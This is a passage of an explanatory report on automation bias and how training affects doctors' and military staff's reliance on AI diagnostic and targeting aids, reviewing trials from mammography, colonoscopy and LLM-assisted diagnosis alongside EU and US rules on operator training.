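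Yan Chen and colleagues at the University of Nottingham came closer to clinical practice by using a commercial aid and its real errors. Their ten readers had also interpreted the cases without the aid six weeks earlier, which provided the baseline that the Cologne study lacked. Of the cancers that the AI missed, readers found a median of 71% when they worked alone but only 39% when they used the aid, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*.

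This looks like a large rise in omission errors, and eye tracking showed that the readers looked at those cases slightly less often and for slightly less time. But they also cleared 39% of the healthy women whom the AI had wrongly marked, compared with 21% without the aid. That figure should have fallen if they had trusted every mark. Both changes could be partly because the readers were more reluctant to recall women in the second round, whatever the AI showed.

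Even if an AI aid makes readers much less likely to find the cancers it misses, the effect across a whole screening programme can be small. Suppose that eight women in every 1,000 have cancer, the aid misses one of the eight, and readers' chance of finding that one falls from 71% to 39%. Readers would then miss about one extra cancer for every 3,100 women screened.

The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported or standard screening. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that AI support raised detection from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%. Cancers that surfaced between screenings did not become more common. Some readers in the trial may well have followed wrong advice from the AI, but the gains from using it were larger than any resulting harm.

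### What specialist training protects against

In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) tested 20 radiology residents, who are qualified doctors in specialty training. Ten were in their first three years, and the other ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a dedicated rotation in breast imaging.

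Each resident read 15 invented cases with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer. ChatGPT wrote the cases, and two breast radiologists checked them and decided the correct answers. Every case had two versions, one with a suitable estimate and one with an estimate that was off by 33 to 80 percentage points. Residents saw only one version of each case, so the same case came with right advice for some residents and wrong advice for others. This avoids the uneven difficulty of the Cologne experiment.

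| Correct choice of what to do next | With right advice | With wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Early-stage residents, all cases | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Early-stage residents, cancer cases | 92.0% | 48.0% |
| Advanced residents, all cases | 90.7% | 89.3% |
| Advanced residents, cancer cases | 88.0% | 96.0% |

Wrong advice had almost no effect on the advanced residents, but it did affect the much more experienced radiologists in Cologne. Differences between the tasks probably explain this better than differences between the doctors. The residents read written descriptions, so someone had already found and described the abnormality. The wrong estimates also differed greatly from what the description implied, and advanced residents noticed. Their median confidence in the AI was five out of five for right estimates and one for wrong ones, compared with four and three among early-stage residents.

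So specialist training seems to protect doctors well against advice that clashes with findings they can interpret, but less well when they have to judge an ambiguous image. The study can't show how much of the protection came from the breast rotation, because the doctors who had completed it were also further along in their training. It also had no cases without an AI estimate.

Small studies of other images show a similar pattern. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, inexperienced readers rated brain scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 when the AI had wrongly marked something on the same scans. Very experienced readers rated them as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of radiography, reported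 that correct AI feedback raised students' accuracy by 13.0 points, about the same as for participants overall. Wrong feedback lowered students' accuracy by 9.6 points, twice the drop for participants overall.

The experienced readers were more skilled at the task itself, and none of these readers had become more resistant by taking a course about AI.

### What health services and schools teach about AI

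The British health service has published unusually detailed advice on the subject. In Health Education England's *Cognitive biases and appropriate confidence in artificial intelligence (AI)-assisted clinical reasoning*, the body then responsible for training health staff in England recommended that teaching focus on five biases:

| Bias | What the doctor does |
|---|---|
| Automation bias | Accepts the AI's recommendation uncritically |
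| Aversion bias | Distrusts the AI despite strong evidence that it works |
| Alert fatigue | Ignores alerts after too many false ones |
| Confirmation bias | Accepts the AI's output uncritically because it matches a hunch |
| Rejection bias | Dismisses the AI's output because it contradicts a hunch |

Three of the five biases lead mainly to underreliance, so a course built on this list would warn doctors against too much suspicion as well as too little. Clinicians and others interviewed for the research thought that current training did not teach doctors enough about such biases.

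The interviewees also suggested that doctors routinely record their own opinion before they see the AI's, then record whether they changed it. The Milan experiment gives some reason to doubt that this prevents much overreliance. The altered advice swayed radiologists in 34% of cases when they read the mammogram first and in 36% when they saw the advice first. Health Education England also acknowledged that showing the AI's output late can lead doctors to reject it wrongly.

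The records themselves may be more valuable. Much as airlines can use recorded flight data, a hospital could use them once a patient's true diagnosis is known to count how often each doctor corrected wrong advice and how often they rejected right advice.

The British guidance does not set teaching hours or an examination. It also predates most doctors' use of chatbots. Health Education England last reviewed it in April 2023 and had planned another review a year later.

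In the United States, Virginia Tech Carilion School of Medicine's *The Real Risk* advises the school's teachers that generic warnings don't prevent automation bias and that trainees should practise questioning AI output. This fits the Berlin experiments, but it is one school's advice, not a national requirement. Doctors at the University of Missouri warned in an editorial, summarised by BMJ Group, that students and trainees were already using generative AI widely while few institutions had policies on it.

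Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, propose a fuller curriculum. Medical students would learn enough about how diseases work to spot an implausible AI answer, and would practise on cases that include plausible but wrong AI suggestions. Residents would state their own reasoning before seeing the AI's. Schools would examine students through spoken case presentations and assess residents while they used AI under supervision. Liu, Han and colleagues based these recommendations on a literature review and did not test whether they work.

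Doctors who have attended a lecture on automation bias may never have to show that it changed how they work, whereas airline pilots have to pass regular simulator checks to keep flying, and these usually cover collision warnings.

Aviation is an imperfect model, though, because its regular checks did not ensure good teaching of monitoring, which inspectors didn't know how to assess. Medicine would face the same problem. A hospital may also use aids from several vendors, each with its own errors and updates, so testing doctors every year on general facts about AI would do little to prepare them for a particular product's mistakes. Even teaching doctors how AI fails may not be enough. In one of the trials Sánchez reviewed, wrong chatbot advice still misled physicians trained in AI literacy.

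### A lecture, a chatbot and 185 students

*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) describes a teaching exercise for second-year medical students who had not yet begun their hospital placements. The students heard a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then worked through a diagnostic case in a web application with a built-in chatbot. They ranked the possible diagnoses before and after using the chatbot, and rated how much it had influenced them.

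Of the 185 students, 65 became more accurate after using the chatbot, 26 became less accurate and 94 stayed the same. The overall improvement was statistically significant. Students who had done worst at first improved most, partly because those who started with a nearly perfect ranking had little room to improve.

Both the students who improved and those who got worse rated the chatbot as more influential than the other students did. Hayden and colleagues took this as a sign that students could not reliably tell helpful influence from harmful. The ratings are weak evidence for that, since a student who changed an answer because of the chatbot would be right to call it influential, whether the change was good or bad. Asking students whether they thought their second ranking was better would have been more informative.

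The exercise also can't show whether the lecture helped, because every student heard it. Perhaps more than 26 would have got worse without it. Still, one student in seven got worse even though the practice immediately followed the lecture. The researchers recommend adding a discussion led by teachers, where students could find out which of their changes had been mistakes.

A randomised trial found less favourable results for beginners using AI. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, gave 111 novice students diagnostic questions with correct AI explanations, misleading ones or none. Misleading explanations reduced accuracy, and correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation. The students' confidence was also not a reliable guide to whether their answers were right. Hayden's students could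 question their chatbot and had already committed to a ranking, and either difference might explain why more of them benefited.

### Whether to learn unaided first

Many teachers worry more about what happens to doctors who always have an aid than about a single wrong answer. Liu and colleagues distinguish "deskilling", in which doctors lose an ability they once had, from "never-skilling", in which trainees never acquire it. In their example, a student who has a chatbot list the possible causes of sudden breathlessness may get a good list but never learn to tell a heart problem from a lung problem.

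People who worry about never-skilling want students to learn to diagnose unaided first. The experiments with residents partly support this view, because residents who could already interpret the findings resisted wrong estimates. *The Real Risk* compares early use of AI to a child using a calculator for every sum at primary school.

One argument for starting with AI is that many students already use it. *When AI Becomes the First Consultant* cites an Austrian survey in which 80% of 438 students had used AI for their studies or assignments. If a school leaves AI out of the early years, many students will probably use it anyway, without a teacher to point out its errors. They will also work with such aids for most of their careers, so at some point they have to learn where the aids fail.

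AI can also help people learn. Liu and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which students on an AI-driven learning platform scored 84.5 on average, compared with 81.7 for the others. The students on the platform also studied for 41.5% longer each day, which alone might explain the difference. The result may not apply to aids that supply a diagnosis, because the platform sets exercises instead.

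Part of the disagreement therefore comes from treating all uses of AI alike. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents reread mammograms with AI and gave their reasons for changing their assessments. Sometimes the AI had drawn their attention to something they had missed, which could teach them what to look for, and sometimes they trusted it more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, trust in the AI was the main reason.

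A compromise is to have trainees commit to a diagnosis on each case before they see the AI's. This gives them practice at both skills, as long as they take the first step seriously and later learn the true diagnosis. Schools also do not have to decide in which year students are ready for AI.

None of these studies settles the question of order, because none assigned trainees to one order or the other and tested them months later without the aid. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* discusses research that tracked people's use of diagnostic aids under senior supervision, along with their AI literacy and critical thinking. But that research relied on self-report surveys, which can't show whether someone can diagnose a patient unaided.

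### Did colonoscopists lose skill?

The best-known evidence of deskilling in medicine comes from experienced doctors. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced an aid that marks possible growths on live colonoscopy video. They looked only at procedures done without the aid, and compared the three months before its introduction with the three months after. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

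The obvious explanation is that doctors had come to depend on the marks and searched less well without them. Six fewer patients in every 100 is a large enough drop to matter, and with 1,443 procedures it is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

But this was a before-and-after comparison, so anything else that changed at the same time could have contributed. The patients in the second period were different people and may have had fewer adenomas to find. The centres were also busier, with 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those that used the aid, compared with 795 in the first. Tired or hurried doctors might have found fewer adenomas even if they had never used AI. Sánchez classes such findings as a "signal", meaning they suggest a hypothesis but don't establish it.

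If the doctors did lose skill, three months is surprisingly fast for people with long experience. They may instead have formed a habit of waiting for the marks, which they could perhaps break with a little practice. The study did not follow them for long enough to show which happened, and it provides little evidence about trainees who have never worked without an aid.

Any loss of unaided skill also has to be weighed against the aid's benefit. In a randomised trial of 685 patients that Sánchez reviewed, the detection rate was 54.8% with a colonoscopy aid and 40.4% without. In another trial, of 1,058 patients, the rates were 29.1% and 20.3%. A hospital that always has the aid running might accept some loss of skill for the higher detection rate. But its doctors would be more likely to miss growths when the aid was out of service, or when it failed to mark one they were no longer looking for.

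A hospital could reduce this risk by scheduling some procedures without the aid and tracking what its doctors find, much as regulators want pilots to fly some approaches by hand. But patients in those sessions might lose the benefit of the aid, so simulated cases may be a better way to practise. To find out whether AI causes the loss of skill, researchers would need to randomly assign doctors to work with or without it and then test everyone unaided.

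### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has two provisions on the training of people who use AI at work. Article 4 covers staff who use AI systems generally. Article 26 requires organisations using high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

The original Article 4 required organisations to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, a "sufficient level" of AI literacy among their staff. In July 2026 the EU softened this with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which requires organisations to take measures to support the development of AI literacy. Lawmakers explained that strict obligations did not suit every organisation and particularly burdened smaller companies. The law firm Steptoe notes that the amended article expects no specific level of literacy.

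The amendments also postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to *AI Act*, a timeline that the European Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* ties the later date to Annex I, Section A of the Act, which includes the EU's medical device laws. Image-reading software generally falls under those laws, and it counts as high-risk if an outside body has to assess it before sale. The original date for such products was August 2027.

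Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the manufacturer to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act names, but it does not mention the opposite tendency to reject good advice, which can also harm patients.

Being aware of a bias is a low standard, since people in Skitka's and the Berlin experiments still followed wrong advice after being warned. The Act also does not prescribe a syllabus, a number of hours or a regular test for overseers, so hospitals will have to decide what training is necessary. A conscientious hospital could let radiologists practise on past scans that its own aid got wrong, mixed with many that it got right, and repeat the exercise after each major update. Another might decide that a short online course on AI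 in general is enough.

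## Doctors with AI training given wrong chatbot advice

All 44 doctors in a 2025 trial in Pakistan had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training, yet those who received some wrong advice from ChatGPT scored 14 points lower than those who received only right advice. Trained doctors can therefore still be misled by wrong advice, but the trial can't show how much the training helped, because it included no untrained doctors. Other trials suggest that doctors also gain less from a good aid than they could, and a course that mainly teaches doubt might make that worse.

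### Errors in three of six cases

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, a computer scientist at the Lahore University of Management Sciences (LUMS), ran the trial with colleagues between June and August 2025. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a course on what large language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. The trial's registration, LUMS's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, also required hands-on practice in prompting and evaluation. Learners may have seen some wrong answers during that practice, but neither description mentions staged errors like those in the Berlin experiments.

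The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. For each case, they could open a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o and use their normal reference sources. Half of the doctors, chosen at random, got recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases. The researchers intended these errors to be subtle and clinically important, but ones a trained doctor should be able to spot.

For each case, doctors named up to three possible diagnoses, listed findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed next steps. Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group they came from.

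| Measure | Right advice in all six cases | Wrong advice in three of the six | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

Chance alone is very unlikely to explain either difference. The plausible range for the first is 8.3 to 19.7 points.

These averages understate the effect of wrong advice because they include three cases in which both groups got correct advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the whole gap came from the three altered cases, and the doctors given wrong advice got the leading diagnosis right in about 62% of them, compared with about 90% for the other doctors.

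A summary in NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some doctors probably never saw the errors. If the errors made no difference to the other 30%, the gap on the altered cases was about 41 points among those who consulted it, compared with 29 among all participants.

### Misled, or just not helped?

The 14-point drop is relative to a comparison group that could also consult ChatGPT, which gave that group correct advice. *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (Qazi, 2026), the abstract of a talk, wrongly describes the drop as relative to unassisted physicians. The drop therefore combines two effects. Some doctors may have abandoned a correct diagnosis because of the wrong advice, while others would have been wrong anyway and missed the help that the comparison group received.

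The second effect could be large. In an earlier trial by the same team, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 trained doctors worked through similar exercises with or without access to the model. Those with access averaged 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those without, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points. If good advice raises scores that much, replacing it with bad advice would lower them considerably even if nobody believed the bad advice.

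To measure the harm directly, the researchers would have needed a third group to diagnose the same six cases without ChatGPT.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports on 260 spoken consultations between 13 Spanish family doctors and simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to every consultation and suggested diagnoses, but the doctor saw them in only some. When the assistant was wrong, doctors who could see its suggestion gave a matching diagnosis in 55.8% of cases. Doctors who couldn't see it still did so in 38.8%, presumably because the same features of the case had misled both doctor and machine.

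Without the hidden suggestions, a reader might have blamed the assistant for all of the matching errors, when about 70% of them might have happened anyway. The remaining difference of 17 points was not statistically significant. Overall, the assistant was useful: doctors included the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% without. (One of the researchers is affiliated with the company that makes it, and the doctors without it were not allowed any other reference source.)

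Some of the Pakistani doctors were probably misled too, since the errors were meant to be ones a trained doctor could catch. The trial doesn't show how many were.

### How to find out what the course did

Everyone in the 2025 trial was trained, so it filled only half of the design needed to judge the course:

| | Right advice | Some wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Trained doctors | Tested | Tested |
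| Untrained doctors | Not tested | Not tested |

If untrained doctors would have scored 60% with the wrong advice, the course helped a lot, but if they would have scored 73%, it did nothing to reduce overreliance.

Researchers could fill in the bottom row by randomly assigning doctors to take the course before or after the test, so that everyone still gets the training. Within each group, they would randomly give some doctors correct advice and others partly wrong advice. Comparing trained and untrained doctors in the right-hand column would show whether the course helps them resist errors. The left-hand column is just as important, because a lower score among trained doctors there would mean that the course had made them reject good advice.

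This would take more doctors. LUMS's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), another registration of the same trial, describes two groups of 25, which the researchers expected to be enough to detect an eight-point difference. Four groups of 25 would be enough to detect a training effect of similar size in each column, but detecting an eight-point difference between the two effects would take roughly 200 doctors. Retesting everyone a few months later would also show whether the benefits last.

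The earlier trial of access to the model doesn't show the effect of training either. In a talk abstract, Qazi credits the 27.5-point gain to an AI literacy intervention, but the doctors without access had taken the training too. The gain is therefore the effect of giving trained doctors the model, and some of it might have come without any training.

### Doctors who gained almost nothing

In an American trial, doctors gained little from a chatbot that nobody had trained them to use. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) describes how 50 doctors in general specialties had an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. Their median score was 76%, compared with 74% for the others. The adjusted difference was two points, with a plausible range from four points worse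 to eight points better.

The researchers also gave the cases to GPT-4 alone, and its median score was 92%. The doctors who used it could therefore have scored much higher by copying more of its answers. Every doctor in that group whose chat records survived had used the model at least once.

This is underreliance only if the doctors saw good advice and rejected it, and they may not have seen it. The researchers had carefully refined the prompt they used to test the model alone, while the doctors had no instruction in prompting and might have asked narrower questions. Doctors may also have settled on a diagnosis before asking and dismissed anything that contradicted it. Sánchez points out that the trial tested none of these explanations.

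The marking scheme may also have favoured the model. Doctors earned points for listing findings for and against each diagnosis and for suggesting next steps. A language model can write such lists quickly and thoroughly, whereas a doctor with about ten minutes per case might leave out something obvious. The scores therefore don't directly measure how often doctors diagnosed patients correctly. When Goh and colleagues compared only the final diagnoses, the doctors with GPT-4 did somewhat better, but the difference could have been due to chance.

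The two explanations call for different teaching, and a lecture on AI's errors would not help much in either case. Doctors who ask poor questions need practice in giving the model the whole case. Doctors who dismiss the model's correct answers need evidence of how their accuracy compares with the model's.

The trained doctors in Pakistan gained far more from the model:

| | American doctors, no AI training | Pakistani doctors, AI training |
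|---|---|---|
| Score without the model | 74% (median) | 42.6% (mean) |
| Score with the model | 76% (median) | 71.4% (mean) |
| Adjusted gain from access | 2 points | 27.5 points |
| Model alone | 16 points above doctors without it | 11.5 points above doctors with it |

The Pakistani doctors closed about 70% of the gap between their unaided score and the model's (27.5 of 39 points), while the Americans closed about an eighth (two of 16). Training might explain part of the difference. But the Pakistani trial also used a newer model and allowed more time, and doctors who score 43% alone have much more to gain than doctors who score 74%. Even with training, the Pakistani doctors did worse than the model alone.

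Similarly, a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that teams of doctors and AI did no better than medical AI alone, according to an essay described in the trade magazine Medical Economics. According to the essay, one reason is that people tend to override algorithms even after learning that the algorithms are more accurate, and this tendency is strongest among highly trained experts.

### A warning beside each recommendation

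After testing trained doctors with an ordinary chatbot, the LUMS team ran a 2026 trial that changed what doctors saw on the screen. Each of the 72 trained physicians had six cases, as in the earlier test. Those who saw two cues beside ChatGPT's recommendations scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw the recommendations alone.

LUMS's *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the trial's registration, explains how the researchers planned to compute the cues. The first was ChatGPT's average accuracy on standard medical datasets, displayed at the top of the panel to remind doctors that it makes mistakes. The second was a coloured signal for the individual case. Three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average of the three ratings set the colour:

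| Signal | Average confidence of the three models |
|---|---|
| Red | Below ChatGPT's average accuracy |
| Orange | Above ChatGPT's average accuracy, but less than 100% |
| Green | 100% |

Suppose ChatGPT's average accuracy is 90% and the three models give ratings of 95%, 90% and 70%. Their average is 85%, which is below 90%, so the signal is red. But if those ratings are well calibrated, the recommendation is still right 85% of the time. Red means the case is riskier than average, and a doctor who takes it to mean "wrong" would reject almost six good recommendations for every bad one.

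Under the registered plan, three of the six recommendations were wrong in both groups. If the 7.6 points are an average over all six cases, several different effects could have produced the same overall result. The cues might have raised scores by about 15 points in the cases with wrong recommendations and left the other scores unchanged. They might also have raised scores by 20 points in those cases and lowered them by almost five in the cases with correct recommendations, because doctors had become too suspicious.

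The two possibilities would have very different effects in a hospital where the aid is right 95% of the time. In the first, the cues would raise average scores by a little under one point. In the second, the cues would lower average scores by about 3.6 points, because the small loss would apply to 95 of every 100 cases and the large gain to only five. Any form of caution looks better in a trial where half of the advice is wrong than it would at work. Reporting the scores separately for right and wrong advice would show which of the two happened.

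The signal may also work better on errors that researchers plant than on real ones. Other models have a fair chance of detecting a mistake inserted into a good recommendation. But a real mistake by ChatGPT might come from a knowledge gap that other models share, so they could all miss it. GPT-5.1 was also one of the three raters, and ChatGPT-5.1 had supplied the original recommendations.

Even so, the trial is encouraging. Its entry rules required every doctor to have at least ten hours of training in using such models, and the cues still improved their scores.

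Other ways of helping doctors judge advice can simply make it more persuasive. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026), three doctors ranked three AI systems' answers to 315 cases by how willing they would be to adopt them. A model that could search the literature and use other tools came first in 49% of cases, compared with 32% for the same model without tools. The doctors sometimes ranked a wrong answer first, but this is weak evidence of overreliance because they had to rank one answer first even if all three were wrong.

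### What to teach when the aid is usually better

Since these trials, AI systems have increased their lead over doctors on difficult written cases. On 22 October 2026, Microsoft researchers published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that works through a case step by step by asking questions and ordering tests. The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on over 300 unusual cases, even though the physicians could use textbooks and the internet. Its investigations also cost less.

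*顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives the scores as about 83% for the system and 36% for the physicians. It describes a system in which one language model plays five doctors: one ranks the likely diagnoses, one chooses tests, one looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, one watches costs and one checks the work. It also describes a patient with leg weakness, repeated falls, bleeding gums and teeth that had loosened and fallen out. GPT-5 alone focused on nerve problems. The five-doctor version linked the bleeding gums to the patient's stomach surgery and lack of fruit, proposed scurvy and confirmed it with a vitamin C test.

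A hospital can't infer from the 83% how accurate such a system would be on its own patients. International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) notes that the study used simulations, not real consultations. The hardest cases came from a medical journal that publishes puzzling cases, and a generalist would normally refer many such patients to a specialist. On more typical emergency cases, the gap was smaller but still large, at 80% against 47%, according to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). Yesil (2026), in *Microsoft Diagnostic AI Beats Generalists On Hard Cases*, attributes most of the system's advantage to the underlying models rather than the five roles, so ordinary chatbots may share much of it.

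The study compared doctors with the system and did not test doctors using it, but the scores give a rough idea of how much doctors could gain by doubting the system's answers. Out of 1,000 of the hardest cases, the system would get about 170 wrong. A doctor who could solve 36% of those could correct about 61, though 36% is optimistic because these cases are probably harder than average. Wrongly rejecting 61 of the system's 830 right answers, or about 7%, would cancel out that benefit. For the emergency cases, the break-even rate is about 12%.

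The doctors in the 2025 Pakistani trial probably exceeded the first of these limits. Even when all of the advice was right, they got the leading diagnosis wrong in 9.5% of cases. They overcame an estimated 62% of wrong recommendations. With these two figures, the joint-accuracy formula suggests that such doctors would do better than the aid only if it were less than about 87% accurate. With a 95% accurate aid, they would get about 89% of cases right, six points worse than someone who copied every answer.

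This is a rough estimate from six cases, but it changes what a course should emphasise. Some of that 9.5% presumably came from doctors who never opened the recommendation, and a course could lower the figure by persuading them to open it. With a 95% accurate aid, that would probably help more than another hour on how chatbots invent facts.

When an aid is more accurate than doctors, their training should also teach them to look for specific reasons to override it. The best reason is usually information the aid didn't have, such as a patient's remark or a physical sign that nobody entered. Another is a finding that contradicts the recommendation. A feeling that the advice is wrong is a weaker reason when the doctor's first impressions are wrong more often than the aid, though an experienced doctor's unease may reflect a real sign that is hard to put into words.

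Doctors who disagree with an aid can often order another test before deciding, unlike a pilot with five seconds to respond. A doctor who thought scurvy was absurd could have checked the patient's vitamin C level before accepting or rejecting the diagnosis. If the test is quick and safe, this makes doubting the aid much less risky. When an aid recommends a dangerous treatment, or sending home someone who may be having a heart attack, a doctor should require more evidence before following it, even if the aid is very accurate.

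Clinical skill remains just as important to teach. Microsoft's system received its findings from a simulation that answered its questions, but on a real ward someone has to take the history and examine the patient, and an aid given a wrong finding will often give wrong advice. The system's next test, at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, will be sorting patients in emergency waiting rooms, where the information is much less tidy than in a written case.

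## Officers and analysts using AI: what current military training teaches

US rules require the armed forces to train and certify people who operate weapons with autonomous functions, but they don't set standards for what a course must contain or how to test whether it worked. The rules don't cover general chatbots, because they are not weapons. Two experiments on AI advice are relevant, though neither tested a military course. In the first, a large one, people who knew a little about AI followed its advice slightly more often than people who knew almost nothing. In the second, which was smaller, experienced military aircrew preferred a human adviser to an equally reliable AI.

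### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) updates Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012, and covers two kinds of weapons. Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further human action. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, although its software may find, track and rank potential targets. Both must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force.

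The directive divides the work of training among several offices:

| Who | Duty |
|---|---|
| The military services | Certify that operators have trained in the system's capabilities, doctrine and tactics |
| The military services | Review training periodically, so that operators and commanders understand the system's limits in realistic conditions, including enemy interference |
| The Pentagon's personnel chief | Oversee policy on training individuals, units and staffs |
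| Regional and other senior commanders | Use each system in a way that fits its operators' training |
| Three senior officials who review new autonomous weapons | Before a weapon enters service, verify that its training, doctrine and controls demonstrably allow human judgment |

To follow the directive, an air-defence school would have to teach crews about known faults such as Patriot's misclassification of aircraft, which Patriot crews were unaware of in 2003. But the directive sets no teaching hours, syllabus or pass mark, so a service could certify operators without measuring how often they accept wrong advice or reject correct advice.

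The senior review, the strictest check on training, doesn't apply to semi-autonomous weapons or to supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases and crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks. The second category covers much of what Patriot and Aegis do. The services still have to train and certify Patriot and Aegis crews, but the three officials don't have to verify the training first. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

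Another weakness is that the directive requires a service to test changes to a weapon's software but to review the training only "periodically". A crew could therefore use a new version of an aid while relying on what they learned about the old version's mistakes.

The central phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment," has also never had a clear definition, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes. An instructor can't tell from it whether an operator with ten seconds to decide should check every recommendation, some of them or none.

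### The changes ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). According to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, this put the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time.

The 90 days ended on 3 September. On 23 September, *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) still treated the 2023 review process as current and its revision as a proposal.

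The memorandum also ordered an "AI for National Security Curriculum" by 3 October. It is meant to teach relevant staff to use AI according to official guidance and to keep up with what the latest systems can and can't do. It would reach many more people than the weapons directive, including intelligence analysts who never operate a weapon. But the memorandum doesn't set a minimum length or require an examination. Because the White House also wants staff to have the most advanced models "without delay", some may get them before they take the course.

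Annual reviews may still be too slow to keep up with the software. Wood and Hamilton write that military models benefit from retraining on new battlefield data, and that small changes to the data can alter a model's behaviour in ways that are hard to trace. Testing one version can take longer than building the next. They propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defence companies so that review happens during development. Their proposal is for weapons reviews, but trainers could also benefit if the advisers told them early about a model's errors.

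In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the directive's review process into law. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would also create a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If instructors had access to it, they could expose trainees to an aid's real errors instead of invented ones.

### Courses for Maven and chatbots

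Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to have computers pick out objects in drone video. Its successor, the Maven Smart System, combines data from satellites, drones and other sources on one map and helps staff find and process possible targets. Users have to judge whether a detection is correct and whether the object is a lawful target, which the detection alone can't establish.

It is unclear how far the weapons directive applies to their work. The directive counts a weapon as semi-autonomous if its software points out possible targets to operators, but it excludes systems that aren't weapons, so it might or might not cover a targeting map used at headquarters. CSIS argues for treating the kill chain, the series of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right, and for changing doctrine and training to match. That would make it much clearer that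 analysts early in the chain need certified training. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* calls only for tighter definitions, because people routinely use terms like "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised" interchangeably.

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took over much of Maven, introduced a course called GEOINT Responsible AI Training in 2024 for people who build or use AI for analysing imagery. A course announcement isn't enough to judge whether the training improves reliance, which depends on details such as whether students practise on the software's real false detections and on objects it missed.

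The Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform for general chatbots, in December 2025, starting with a version of Google's Gemini. It offered all staff free training, which it said would build their confidence in using AI. That is a reasonable aim for people who would otherwise ignore a useful tool, but being confident in using a tool is different from knowing when to rely on its answers. An analyst who becomes more confident in every answer will also accept more wrong ones.

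Chatbots can also leave out important information, and it is hard to teach people to catch this. An analyst who asks for a summary of 50 intelligence reports can check a surprising claim against its source. But to notice that the summary has left out an important report, the analyst has to know what was in all 50. Failing to notice is an omission error, much like missing a fault because no alarm sounded, and the Berlin experiments suggest that practice at spotting wrong statements would do little to prevent it.

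Britain's Ministry of Defence is somewhat more specific. Its 2022 policy on military AI, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires staff to understand the systems they work with at a level that suits their role, which can include knowing when not to use a system. In November 2024 the ministry issued a rulebook, JSP 936, for putting the policy's principles into practice. Tying the required understanding to a role and a system is sensible, since a pilot and an intelligence analyst need to know about different errors. But this too is a requirement, and it doesn't show what British officers learn or how they then behave.

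An accident inquiry can show more than a list of qualifications. A list for the Gettysburg's sailors, for example, would not have shown that they trusted failing equipment or had trained too little with the rest of their group.

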